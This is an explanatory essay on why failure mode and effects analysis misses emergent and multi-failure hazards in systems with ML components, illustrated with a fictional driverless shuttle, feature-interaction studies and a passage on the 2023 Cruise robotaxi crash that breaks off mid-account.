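# Limits of failure mode and effects analysis for emergent failures in systems with machine-learning components

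## How failure mode and effects analysis works

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding the weak points of a design before anyone relies on it. Engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, work out how each failure would affect the whole system, and decide which failures need a safeguard. They record the results in a table called a worksheet. Each row covers one failure mode, which is one way a part can stop doing what its designers require.

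Many of the products that engineers analyse with FMEA now contain ML components, such as object detectors, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Critics of FMEA argue that accidents in such products often arise from interactions between parts, which a table of individual parts does not cover. Defenders answer that FMEA still finds failures that other methods miss, and that nobody intended it to be used alone.

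### Origins and current guidance

The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s and documented it in 1949 as procedure MIL-P-1629, according to IEEE's reference page *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about both the year and the inventor; some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota both used it earlier. The Society of Automotive Engineers' *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001) places the first formal methods in the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry began to need them.

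In *Component Failure Effect on Systems* (1963), Parkhill and Pauperas of Douglas, an aircraft maker that worked on the Saturn rocket, described a "totem pole" of components, any one of which could cause the loss of the system by failing alone. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) applied the same kind of analysis to Apollo hardware to find the items that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew.

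*A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Potts, 1977), a thesis by a US Air Force captain, reported that the Air Force required an FMEA on every major purchase but gave its managers almost nothing that explained the method, so each contractor followed its own interpretation. The Department of Defense gave all its branches a common procedure in *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which excluded software. Separately, Ford's 1988 manual extended the method from product design to manufacturing, and by 1994 the American car industry had turned that manual into an SAE standard.

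Two documents now set the general pattern for FMEA. The international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software, processes that include human action, and the interfaces among them. Because it is generic, it offers no specific guidance for safety applications. In the car industry, the AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook, written jointly by the American (AIAG) and German (VDA) industry associations, replaced the earlier American manual in 2019. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) supplements the handbook and presents FMEA alongside fourteen other methods.

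### A driverless shuttle, and some definitions

An invented vehicle makes the method easier to follow. Suppose that a driverless shuttle carries ten passengers around a campus at up to 25 kilometres per hour, on roads that it shares with pedestrians and cyclists. The shuttle and all its figures are fictional. Its six main parts are:

- a camera detector, an ML component that turns video images into a list of people, vehicles and obstacles;
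- a lidar detector, a second ML component that does the same from laser range measurements;
- a tracker, conventional software that joins successive detections into one track per object, with a position and a speed;
- a planner, also conventional software, which computes the shuttle's path and speed ten times a second;
- a brake controller, which turns a requested deceleration into brake pressure;
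- a remote assistance centre, where human operators look at the images from a stopped shuttle and approve or refuse a way around an obstruction.

A failure happens to a part, as when the brake controller receives a request to slow down and applies no pressure. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm in some situations, whether or not any part has failed. The shuttle is in a hazardous state when it is moving towards a person on a crossing and is too close to stop. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) defines a hazard similarly, as a state that violates the system's safety requirements and can therefore cause a loss. A part can also fail without creating much of a hazard, as when the brake controller stops working in a parked shuttle.

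An emergent failure is harmful system behaviour that comes from how the parts interact and that an engineer could not identify by examining any part alone. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, use "emergent" in this sense, for phenomena that can be described well only in terms of interactions between components. For example, the shuttle's cabin heater might run whenever the temperature is below 22 degrees, and a separate air conditioner whenever it is above 20. Each machine passes its own test, but between those two temperatures both run at once, and on a long day they drain the battery and strand the passengers.

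FMEA works from the bottom up. The analyst starts with a component failure, such as weak brake pressure, and traces its effects up to the whole vehicle. Top-down methods start with an unwanted event, such as the shuttle hitting a pedestrian, and work back to possible causes, such as a failure to detect the pedestrian, a wrong value for her speed in the planner, or weak brakes. Fault tree analysis (FTA), which joins such causes with AND and OR gates, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions, are both top-down.

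The distinction between top-down and bottom-up analysis is a little less clear in practice than in textbooks. The IEC standard compares both approaches to FMEA, because a team with only an early sketch of a design may have to begin with the functions of the whole vehicle and add components later. In each row of the worksheet, the analyst still reasons from a failure to its effects.

### The procedure, step by step

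The analyst first divides the system into parts and decides how small those parts should be. A brake controller, for example, could count as one part, as a circuit board, a sensor and a program, or as several hundred electronic components. SAE defines bottom-up analysis as starting at the lowest level of this hierarchy and moving up one level at a time, but someone has to choose the lowest level. The Department of Defense based that choice partly on consequences, requiring contractors by default to carry the analysis down to the lowest level at which a failure could be catastrophic or critical.

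Each part then needs a function with a standard of performance. "Detects objects" is too vague for anyone to tell when the part has failed. "Lists every object taller than 30 centimetres within 40 metres, ten times a second" is better because an engineer can compare the output with the road. The Department of Defense explicitly required contractors to define failure in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits.

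Most failure modes follow from negating a part's function. The part delivers nothing, delivers the wrong thing, delivers it late, or delivers it when it was not requested. The analyst has to distinguish the failure mode from its cause and its effect, which are easy to confuse. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a real collision avoidance system with a radar and a camera. In one of their examples, the failure mode is a false activation of the brakes, the cause is a defect in the software that determines brake pressure, and the effect is a possible crash between two cars.

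The central step of the method is tracing the effects of a failure upward through the system. The Department of Defense distinguished the local effect (on the part itself), the effect at the next level up, and the end effect (on the whole system). Sulaman and colleagues explain that an effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the level above. For example, the shuttle's lidar detector may report a cloud of exhaust vapour as a solid object. The local effect is that the detector's output contains an object that does not exist. At the next level, the perception system gives the planner a track for that object. The end effect is that the shuttle brakes hard on an empty road and a standing passenger falls. While tracing these effects, the analyst assumes that every other part is working. This is called the single-failure assumption.

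At this stage, the analyst supposes that something has failed, whatever its reliability figures, and works out what would follow, without claiming that the failure is likely. Potts called FMEA a deterministic analysis for this reason.

In the common scheme, the team scores each row from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how hard the failure is to catch in time), then multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. Sulaman and colleagues use five-point scales, which give a maximum of 125 instead of 1,000. Both they and Rismani and colleagues print a detection score that rises with the chance of catching the failure. Multiplying by such a score would rank easily caught failures higher, so the usual convention gives 10 to a failure that nobody is likely to notice.

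Finally, the team chooses safeguards, starting with the rows that matter most. A safeguard may remove the cause, add a second part to do the same job, raise an alarm, or give an operator a procedure to follow. The team can then score the row again to see whether the safeguard helped. According to the foreword to the Department of Defense's procedure, probably the greatest criticism of FMEA is its limited use in improving designs, which happens because analysts work too late in the process and in isolation from the designers. Three years later, *The Evolution and Practical Applications of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses* (Dussault, 1983), a survey for the US Air Force, still listed results that arrive too late to change the design among the common problems, along with cost and the difficulty of obtaining accurate failure data.

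### The shuttle's worksheet

The worksheet below has one row for each part. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection, each rated from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The last figure in each row is the product of the three ratings.

| Part and function | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect, from the part up to the shuttle | Safeguards | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector: list people, vehicles and obstacles in view, ten times a second | Missed object: a pedestrian in view is absent from the list | Low sun; few crouching people in the training data | No camera detection; tracker has lidar data only and starts the track later; shuttle brakes late and hard | Lidar detector covers the same area; tests in low sun; lower speed in glare | 7 × 5 × 6 = 210 |
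| Lidar detector: list objects taller than 30 cm within 40 m, ten times a second | False object: an object on the list where the road is clear | Exhaust vapour or spray | Tracker opens a track for nothing; planner requests a hard stop; standing passengers fall | Track opens only after three detections in a row; handrails; seat belts | 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 |
| Tracker: keep one track per object, with position and speed | Wrong speed on a track | Software swaps two pedestrians who cross paths | Planner's forecast has a pedestrian leaving the road who is in fact entering it; shuttle brakes late | Limit on how fast a track's speed may change; extra clearance near groups | 7 × 3 × 7 = 147 |
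| Planner: compute a path with safe clearance every 0.1 seconds | No new path in time | Computer overload in a crowded scene | Brake controller keeps the old request; shuttle follows an outdated path | Timer that triggers a controlled stop after 0.3 seconds without a path | 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 |
| Brake controller: produce the requested deceleration | Too little brake pressure | Pressure sensor reads high | Shuttle needs more distance to stop and may hit a person or vehicle | Second pressure sensor; check of actual against requested deceleration; separate emergency brake | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 |
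| Remote assistance centre: answer a stopped shuttle within 60 seconds | No answer | Lost mobile connection; all operators busy | Shuttle stays where it is and blocks the lane; passengers wait | Second mobile network; doors that passengers can open; staff on campus | 3 × 5 × 1 = 15 |

A real worksheet would be much longer. The camera detector would need further rows for false objects, wrong positions and late output, and the brake controller would need one for unrequested braking.

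Multiplying the three scores can rank a severe failure below a milder one. Weak brake pressure has the worst possible severity but comes fourth, behind a phantom object that throws a few passengers off balance, because the team expects weak pressure to be rare and has good means of catching it. Most engineers would address the brakes sooner. The IEC standard therefore allows teams to rank rows by severity alone, and it offers a matrix and an alternative calculation beside the usual product. The Department of Defense sorted failures into four severity classes, from catastrophic to minor, and never relied on a product of three scores. It also required a separate list of single failure points, which are items whose failure would bring down the system with no redundancy or alternative procedure to compensate.

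### Why an ML component can have a row

Two of the six rows concern ML components, which fail differently from the rockets and pumps the method was first used on. A neural network does not crack, leak or wear out. When the camera detector misses a pedestrian, the program is still running normally, and an inspection of the computer would find nothing broken.

The same difficulty arose earlier with ordinary software. Sulaman and colleagues note that software components often behave incorrectly rather than fail in the traditional way. Dussault described a software version of FMEA that starts from the program's requirements and treats any departure from them as a failure. Each worksheet row needs a function, an observable output and a standard to compare it with, and a trained model can have all three. VDA lists AI models, alongside operating systems and drivers, among the software that a risk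 analysis should cover, but it also says that the current form of FMEA has methodological limits for software.

An object detector has three obvious failure modes to start with. It can miss an object that is on the road, report a false object that isn't there, or produce its output late. Late output can do harm even when it is accurate. At 25 kilometres per hour the shuttle covers about seven metres every second, so a list of objects that arrives half a second late describes the scene as it was when the shuttle was about three and a half metres further back.

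The standard of performance takes more thought for a camera detector than for a pump, because no detector finds every object in every image. If every missed object in a frame counted as a failure, the detector would fail constantly. A sensible team would set a limit, for example by counting a failure only when a pedestrian within 30 metres is missing from the detector's list for three frames in a row. Engineers can then run the detector on recorded drives in which people have marked every pedestrian by hand, count how often it fails, and use that rate to set the occurrence score.

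## What examining one component failure at a time leaves out

An engineering team can fill in every row of the shuttle's worksheet correctly and still miss a way for the shuttle to hit someone. Two critics give different reasons for this. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues that looking for failing parts is different from looking for danger. Heidy Khlaaf argues that FMEA suits parts that break at random, and that software and ML components do not break that way.

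### Leveson: reliable parts, unsafe system

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A chemical plant may reliably make its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood, and an operator who averts an accident by departing from the written procedure is unreliable but safe.

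Applied to FMEA, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An accident is a loss caused by the system as a whole.
2. A component fails only when it departs from its own requirements.
3. An accident can happen while every component meets its requirements.
4. FMEA looks only for component failures and their effects.
5. Therefore FMEA misses some accidents.

The claim that accidents can happen while every component meets its requirements needs the most support. Leveson's example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front supports it better than the chemical plant, where a leak may simply come from a broken valve. The driver's brakes did everything their designers required. But an analyst could count the driver as a component that failed to brake in time, so the example depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

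Leveson goes further than the conclusion above and calls bottom-up reliability techniques such as FMEA "not appropriate for safety analysis". That would follow from the premises only if a method that misses some hazards were no use for finding the others. Weak brake pressure in the shuttle is both a reliability problem and a hazard, and FMEA finds it. Leveson grants something close to this when she discusses a pressurised tank that corrodes and bursts. She writes that designing to prevent the failures works well for an example with only physical failures, though it leaves out indirect factors, such as financial pressure to keep running an ageing tank at full pressure. She also considers fault trees inadequate when they focus on component failure, so her objection is to the focus on failure, whether the analysis is bottom-up or top-down.

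### Khlaaf: random and systematic failures

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to AI researchers borrowing FMEA from hardware safety. She wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits. It is dated 7 March 2023 but was not posted to the preprint server arXiv until June 2026, so the AI systems it mentions, such as GPT-3 and Bard, are from early 2023.

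Khlaaf argues that hardware components fail at random, as when radiation upsets an electronic part, and that engineers can measure the mean time between such failures. Software failures are systematic. If two threads wrongly use the same variable at the same time, the error comes from the design, and only a change to the design will remove it. ML components add a further difficulty, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf concludes that techniques developed for random failures will not uncover the design problems that make AI systems fail. She also objects, much as Leveson does, that emergent failures fall outside FMEA's scope because it focuses on failing parts.

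Khlaaf's objection about randomness applies mainly to FMEA's occurrence score. An analyst can trace the effects of a missed pedestrian without knowing a failure rate, and the method is the same whether the cause is radiation, a bug or a gap in the training data.

Suppose tests show the camera detector missing one pedestrian in a thousand, and every miss happens in low sun, which accounts for 2 per cent of the pedestrians in the test drives. The detector then misses one pedestrian in twenty in low sun and none in other light. An occurrence score based on the average would fit neither condition, and a shuttle whose route runs west in the late afternoon would be far more dangerous than its worksheet would indicate. Khlaaf proposes assessing risk within an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which designers intend the system to work. She leaves estimating the likelihoods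 to later research.

### What the worksheet leaves blank

Leveson recounts a ferry accident in which much more than the failed part mattered. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had returned to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light for them.

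An FMEA of the departure procedure could easily have included a row for open doors, with an indicator light as the safeguard. The effect column would have been harder to fill in, because the effect depended on other conditions. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. The accident report speculated that if the *Herald* had been travelling below 18 knots, and not in shallow water, people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the doors and close them. The car deck also had no dividers, so the water moved to one side as the ferry turned.

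This notation, which comes from neither Leveson nor Khlaaf, helps to distinguish the things that examining one failure at a time leaves out. Let *F* be the set of failed parts and how each one failed. Let *s* be the situation, such as the speed, the weather and who is on the road, and let *h* be the history, meaning what happened earlier and in what order. *H*(*F*, *s*, *h*) is true when the system is in a hazardous state and false otherwise.

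A worksheet has rows only for cases in which *F* has exactly one member, so it omits cases where nothing has failed and *F* is empty, as well as cases where *F* has two or more members. In each row, a single effect entry usually has to cover every situation and every history.

### When two parts fail together

The number of cases grows quickly once more than one part can fail. For a system with 20 components, each with 5 failure modes, the worksheet has 20 × 5 = 100 rows. There are 190 pairs of components, and each pair can fail in 5 × 5 = 25 ways, which makes 4,750 double failures. There are 1,140 sets of three components, and each set can fail in 125 ways, which makes 142,500 triple failures. An analyst who took ten minutes per case and worked forty hours a week would finish the single failures in about 17 hours, the double failures in about 20 weeks, and the triple failures in more than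 eleven years.

Most of those pairs would be harmless or no worse than the more severe of the two failures alone. The pairs that matter tend to combine the failure of a part with the failure of its safeguard. In the shuttle's worksheet, a pedestrian missed by the camera detector scores 7 for severity because the lidar detector still detects her and the shuttle brakes late. A row for a pedestrian missed by the lidar detector would rely on the camera in the same way. If both detectors miss her, the shuttle does not brake and the severity is 10, but neither row contains that outcome.

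A team can underestimate double failures by multiplying the two detectors' miss rates, because that calculation assumes the detectors err independently. If each missed one pedestrian in a thousand, both would be expected to miss the same one only once in a million, which may seem too rare to worry about. But heavy spray, for example, could blind both at once, making double failures more common.

The organisations that publish guidance on FMEA accept this limit. IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), an edition of the international standard that was replaced in 2018, treats each failure mode as independent and calls FMEA unsuitable for dependent failures or failures that result from a sequence of events. For these it suggests fault trees or Markov analysis, which models a system as moving between states with given probabilities. IEC also asks analysts to indicate combinations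 of failure modes wherever possible, with extra modelling to estimate how likely they are. Analysts can therefore note a combination in an FMEA, but the method gives them no systematic way to find one.

PTC, which sells FMEA software, warns in its manual page *Limitations of FMEAs* that the method gives limited insight into multiple failures and into effects on redundant items, such as the shuttle's two detectors. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance warns that analysts who examine equipment failures one by one may overlook important combinations. According to the guidance, the method's primary use is to verify that no single component failure can cause a catastrophe. This is useful to know about a shuttle, but it doesn't establish that the shuttle is safe.

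### When no part fails

In 2006, the IEC defined failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function. Leveson points out that nothing can count as a failure if nobody has specified or assumed a requirement.

The shuttle's camera detector shows how a reasonable requirement can hide a problem. The team counts a failure only when the detector misses a nearby pedestrian for three frames in a row, and the tracker opens a track only after three detections in a row. A pedestrian walking behind a fence might repeatedly appear in one frame and vanish for the next two. The detector meets its requirement because it never misses her in three consecutive frames, and the tracker correctly opens no track from the camera because it never receives three consecutive detections. The shuttle has lost the use of its camera for that pedestrian, but the team has no failure to enter in the worksheet.

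Requirements can also leave out effects on other people. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated vehicle required to move into the correct lane for an approaching turn, which it could do by cutting in front of somebody. She derives a separate safety requirement that the vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, decelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. If the team had written only the first requirement, an FMEA of the planner would list ways to miss the correct lane but not the possibility of forcing a cyclist to swerve.

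VDA, the German car industry association, states in its November 2025 volume that FMEA does not guarantee a complete risk analysis, because the analysis is based on the systems, processes and functions known when the team carries it out. Risks from "undetected, unspecified or unmodelled states" fall outside its scope. VDA considers this especially significant for software, where complex state transitions and emerging behaviour can occur. It repeats the warning for FMEA-MSR, a variant that adds monitoring and system response during customers' use of the vehicle but still works from known and defined operating states.

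People who build ML components may often leave system states unmodelled. One of the 30 practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire ML system. One interview cannot show how widespread the problem is, but a team without such a model has many unmodelled states.

### When order and duration matter

The same set of failures *F* can produce different outcomes if the failures occur in a different order, which makes the history *h* different. Suppose the shuttle's emergency brake jams in January, and nobody notices because nobody has needed it. In March the brake controller produces too little pressure, the emergency brake does not respond, and the shuttle runs into a parked van. If the controller instead produces too little pressure in January, the emergency brake stops the shuttle, and the operator takes the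 shuttle out of service. The shuttle is then in a garage when the emergency brake jams in March.

A worksheet would have one row for each brake and would not record the order in which they failed. An analyst can write "dangerous if the emergency brake has already jammed" in the effect column, but only after thinking of that sequence. *FMEA(C) limits*, part of the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, explains that a careful FMEA accounts for every failure mode if the team has omitted no element of the system and knows every way that each element can fail. Even then, it gives no exhaustive list of common modes and no systematic evaluation of combinations. The concluding chapter separates limits that come from poor information from those of the method itself, which is unsuited to representing a system's dynamics and the time dimension.

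A similar problem arises when a failure persists. If the lidar detector reports one phantom object, the shuttle stops hard once. If it reports one every half minute on a foggy morning, the remote assistance centre may have no operators left to help a shuttle that really is stuck. A "false object" row would have to cover both cases with one severity score.

### The case that critics attack a poor version of FMEA

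Defenders of FMEA can reply that much of this criticism is about component-level worksheets filled in mechanically. An analyst can also write rows for functions, and the current IEC standard allows rows for the interfaces between parts. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that a functional FMEA can cover all aspects of a system.

VDA describes a design FMEA in seven steps, several of which deal with connections. After planning, the team maps the parts of the system and identifies the interfaces between them. It then links the functions in a network, assigns malfunctions to each function, and links those malfunctions in a second network, so that a wrong output from one function can appear as the cause of a malfunction in another. For software, VDA tells the team to look for faulty state transitions, incomplete requirements, incomplete interface definitions and inadequate error control. Leveson's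 argument, however, suggests that FMEA cannot find incomplete requirements.

If the team followed that procedure properly, it could catch the flickering pedestrian. The team would write a row for the interface between the camera detector and the tracker, with the function "deliver enough consecutive detections to open a track for every pedestrian within 30 metres". Negating that function gives the failure mode "too few consecutive detections", and searching for its causes would lead the team to compare the two three-frame rules. The team would also find that the cabin heater and air conditioner together drain the battery if it set a limit on their combined energy use. In both cases, the team can enter a harmful interaction between two working parts in the worksheet as a single failure of a larger function.

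Khlaaf also sees a use for FMEA, as a technique for component-level defects that engineers should apply within a wider risk framework covering the whole system's behaviour. She lists it among the assessments appropriate to hardware components, and notes that designers of control and instrumentation systems use it with fault trees to decide how dependable a safety function must be. For emergent behaviour, she calls for additional techniques such as STPA or a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. On this reading, AI developers go wrong when they adopt FMEA without that wider framework.

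In interviews by Rismani and colleagues, a research scientist said that FMEA at first glance ignored the social setting in which people use a system. A product manager thought that analysts who understood where a model would be deployed could think of failures not specific to one component. These were first impressions, since the interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering and had only about five minutes of introduction to each method.

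### Which limits belong to the method

The single-failure limit is part of FMEA itself, because no team can work through 142,500 combinations of three failures by hand. Extensions of FMEA can add selected pairs of failures, but teams need something other than the basic worksheet to select them. Teams can reduce the problem with little effort by asking, for every safeguard in the table, what would happen if it had already failed. A team is using the method carelessly if it lists the lidar detector as protection against a missed pedestrian without asking when the lidar would miss her too.

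The limit that comes from requirements is partly a matter of bad practice and partly a limit of FMEA itself. Bad practice includes a vague standard for the camera detector or an interface that nobody analysed, and VDA's procedure gives a team a fair chance of correcting these. But FMEA tests each function against requirements that people have already written or can be prompted to write. The row for consecutive detections works well once somebody has realised that the tracker needs them, but nothing in the procedure ensures that anybody will. Similarly, the shuttle's designers could negate every function on their list without finding one that is missing from it.

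Any analysis of a design on paper has some of this difficulty. A top-down method also depends on a model of the system, and its analysts can also forget things. But because they start from the harm, they have a reason to look for causes even when every listed part is working. Studies that compare the methods address whether this leads analysts to find more hazards in practice.

FMEA itself also does not model time. A better analyst can note in the effect column which failures may stay hidden and for how long, but calculating what the shuttle will do after thirty seconds of intermittent detections takes a simulation or another model that represents time.

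Treating a finished worksheet as proof that a system is safe misuses the method. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the criticality-ranked form of FMEA mainly for designers of reasonably simple systems, and warns that teams can overlook safety when they reuse data from reliability projects that excluded human error. A complete worksheet for the shuttle would support the claim that no single listed failure leads to a catastrophe, as long as the listed safeguards work.

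## Hazards with no failed component

Suppose the shuttle is driving past a parked delivery van at 18 kilometres per hour when a child steps out from behind it, four metres ahead of the shuttle. The tracker needs three detections in a row before it opens a track, and the planner and brakes need a little longer, so the shuttle travels for half a second, or 2.5 metres, before it starts to slow. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it would need another 2.5 metres to stop. It has only 1.5 metres left, so it hits the child at about 11 kilometres per hour.

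An engineer who went through the worksheet afterwards, part by part, would find nothing to report:

| Part | Requirement | What the part did | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Never miss a pedestrian in view within 30 m for three frames in a row | Listed the child in every frame once she was in view | No failure |
| Lidar detector | List every object in its line of sight taller than 30 cm and within 40 m | Listed the child in every frame once she was in its line of sight | No failure |
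| Tracker | Open a track after three detections in a row | Opened a track on the third detection | No failure |
| Planner | Keep one metre from every tracked object, or request a full stop | Kept one metre from the van, then requested a full stop for the child | No failure |
| Brake controller | Produce the requested deceleration | Produced 5 metres per second squared | No failure |
| Remote assistance centre | Answer a stopped shuttle within 60 seconds | Answered in 20 seconds | No failure |

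The shuttle was in a hazardous state before the child moved, because it was going too fast to stop in time for anyone who might step out. At 10 kilometres per hour it could have stopped in 2.2 metres. Nobody had written a requirement to slow down beside places where a person could be hidden.

### Functional insufficiency and triggering conditions

The car industry has separate standards for hazards that come from faults and hazards that do not. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and it assumes that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) drops that assumption and covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) in vehicles that depend on sensors and complex algorithms to understand their surroundings.

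The central term in ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is an incomplete or mistaken specification, such as one that lets a car with adaptive cruise control follow too closely. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either one contributes to hazardous behaviour only when a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's limited accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

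In the shuttle's collision, the missing speed rule is an insufficiency of specification and the child stepping out from behind the van is the triggering condition. In the notation *H*(*F*, *s*, *h*), the set of failed parts *F* is empty, and whether the hazard occurs depends on the situation *s*.

ISO judges an insufficiency by whether it contributes to hazardous behaviour, so the same event can be classified differently under ISO 21448 and in an FMEA. Under the camera detector's three-frame rule, a two-frame miss is not a failure, but it is still a performance insufficiency if it makes the shuttle brake too late. ISO notes that such insufficiencies are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning, and it includes those of AI-based algorithms in the standard's scope.

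ISO also separates insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only together with an insufficiency in another part. The camera detector's weakness in low sun is in the second group as long as the lidar detector still detects the pedestrian.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. For the shuttle, a pedestrian on a marked crossing at noon is known and safe. A pedestrian in low sun is known and unsafe until the team makes the shuttle slow down in glare. The child behind the van was unknown and unsafe. An umbrella blowing across the road might be unknown and safe, if nobody has thought about it but the shuttle would handle it safely.

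According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, developers have to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe scenarios. A worksheet can help with the known scenarios. For the unknown ones, ISO's guidance includes long test drives, simulation, and monitoring of vehicles already in use.

Test drives can put an upper bound on how often unknown unsafe scenarios occur, but the distances are long. If such scenarios turn up at random once every 100,000 kilometres on average, the chance of driving *d* kilometres without meeting one is *e* to the power −*d*/100,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent at about 300,000 kilometres, so a team needs that many uneventful kilometres to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below one per 100,000 kilometres. One shuttle covering 120 kilometres a day would take almost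 seven years. The team would then have a bound on the rate but would not know which scenarios to put in the worksheet.

### When two correct functions conflict

Telephone engineers met a related problem long before driverless shuttles existed. Call waiting alerts a subscriber who is already on the phone to a second caller. Call forwarding when busy sends the second caller to another number. If a subscriber has both, the network can alert the subscriber or forward the call, and either choice defeats one of the services. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003), a review of research on telephone services, gives a more awkward case with three people. Anna blocks calls from her phone to Carl. Ben forwards his calls to Carl when he is busy. If Anna rings Ben while he is on the phone, the network must either connect her to Carl despite her block or ignore Ben's forwarding.

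In one class of methods that Calder and colleagues review, features interact if they satisfy their required properties individually but not when combined. An FMEA row for call forwarding would list calls that go nowhere or to the wrong number. The row would not lead an analyst to Anna's block, which belongs to a different customer. Calder and colleagues considered both manual inspection and simple testing intractable for finding such conflicts, because the number of scenarios grows explosively with the number of features.

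Zave, in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, adds that some interactions are helpful and that the line between good and bad ones is often subjective. Someone therefore has to decide what the combined system should do before an analyst can tell which interactions are hazards.

In a car, many of those questions are settled on safety grounds, and the conflicts often involve the brakes. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) studied a system from IEE, a Luxembourg company, with four driving features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and automated emergency braking. All four could command the brakes and the throttle, so an integration component chose between conflicting commands at every time step. For example, if cruise control commanded acceleration while pedestrian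 protection commanded braking, the component's rules might give priority to braking. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about, which gave the researchers two systems to test.

The researchers ran each system in a driving simulator with a car ahead, a pedestrian, a traffic sign and ten possible levels of fog. A search program varied the starting positions and speeds, kept the tests that came closest to exposing a problem, and combined and altered them to make new ones. It scored each test between 0 and 3, with lower scores better, according to how far the test had progressed through these stages:

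1. It makes the integration component use a particular branch of its rules.
2. It makes that component replace a feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking.
3. It makes the car violate the safety requirement that the overridden feature was responsible for, such as avoiding pedestrians.

A test counted as a feature interaction failure only if it broke a safety requirement with all four features running but not with the responsible feature running alone. The researchers compared their full search with two simpler ones. One aimed only to cover the branches, and the other aimed to cover the branches and violate the requirements but left out the middle stage. They ran each search twenty times on each system for twelve hours. The full search found an average of 5.9 failures in the first system and 7.2 in the second, compared with 2.1 and 2.8 for the search without the middle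 stage and 0.4 and 1.8 for the search that aimed only at coverage.

Every search exercised every branch of the integration rules in every run. A team that stopped after testing each rule would therefore have missed most of the failures, because whether a rule was dangerous depended on the speeds, distances and weather in which it applied.

IEE's engineers reviewed four of the failures, chosen at random. They agreed that interactions between features had caused the failures, that no single feature was faulty, and that they had not known about these failures before. They also worked out how to change the integration rules to avoid them. The review is only limited evidence that the findings are realistic, because it covered four cases from one company, which helped to fund the research, and the tests used simulated models rather than cars.

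The same group later used software to fix such conflicts, in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* (Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020). Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) applied search-based testing to scenes in which several automated vehicles affect one another, in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*.

### The Cruise crash

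On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the causes. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Neither report is independent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places.

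The taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because an ML component correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The taxi's software had also forecast paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for collisions between other road users.

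The Nissan hit her at about 35 kilometres per hour, and she ended up in the taxi's lane, about six and a half metres ahead of it. According to Exponent, the taxi would have avoided her if it had started braking at that moment. It sent a braking command about half a second later and hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

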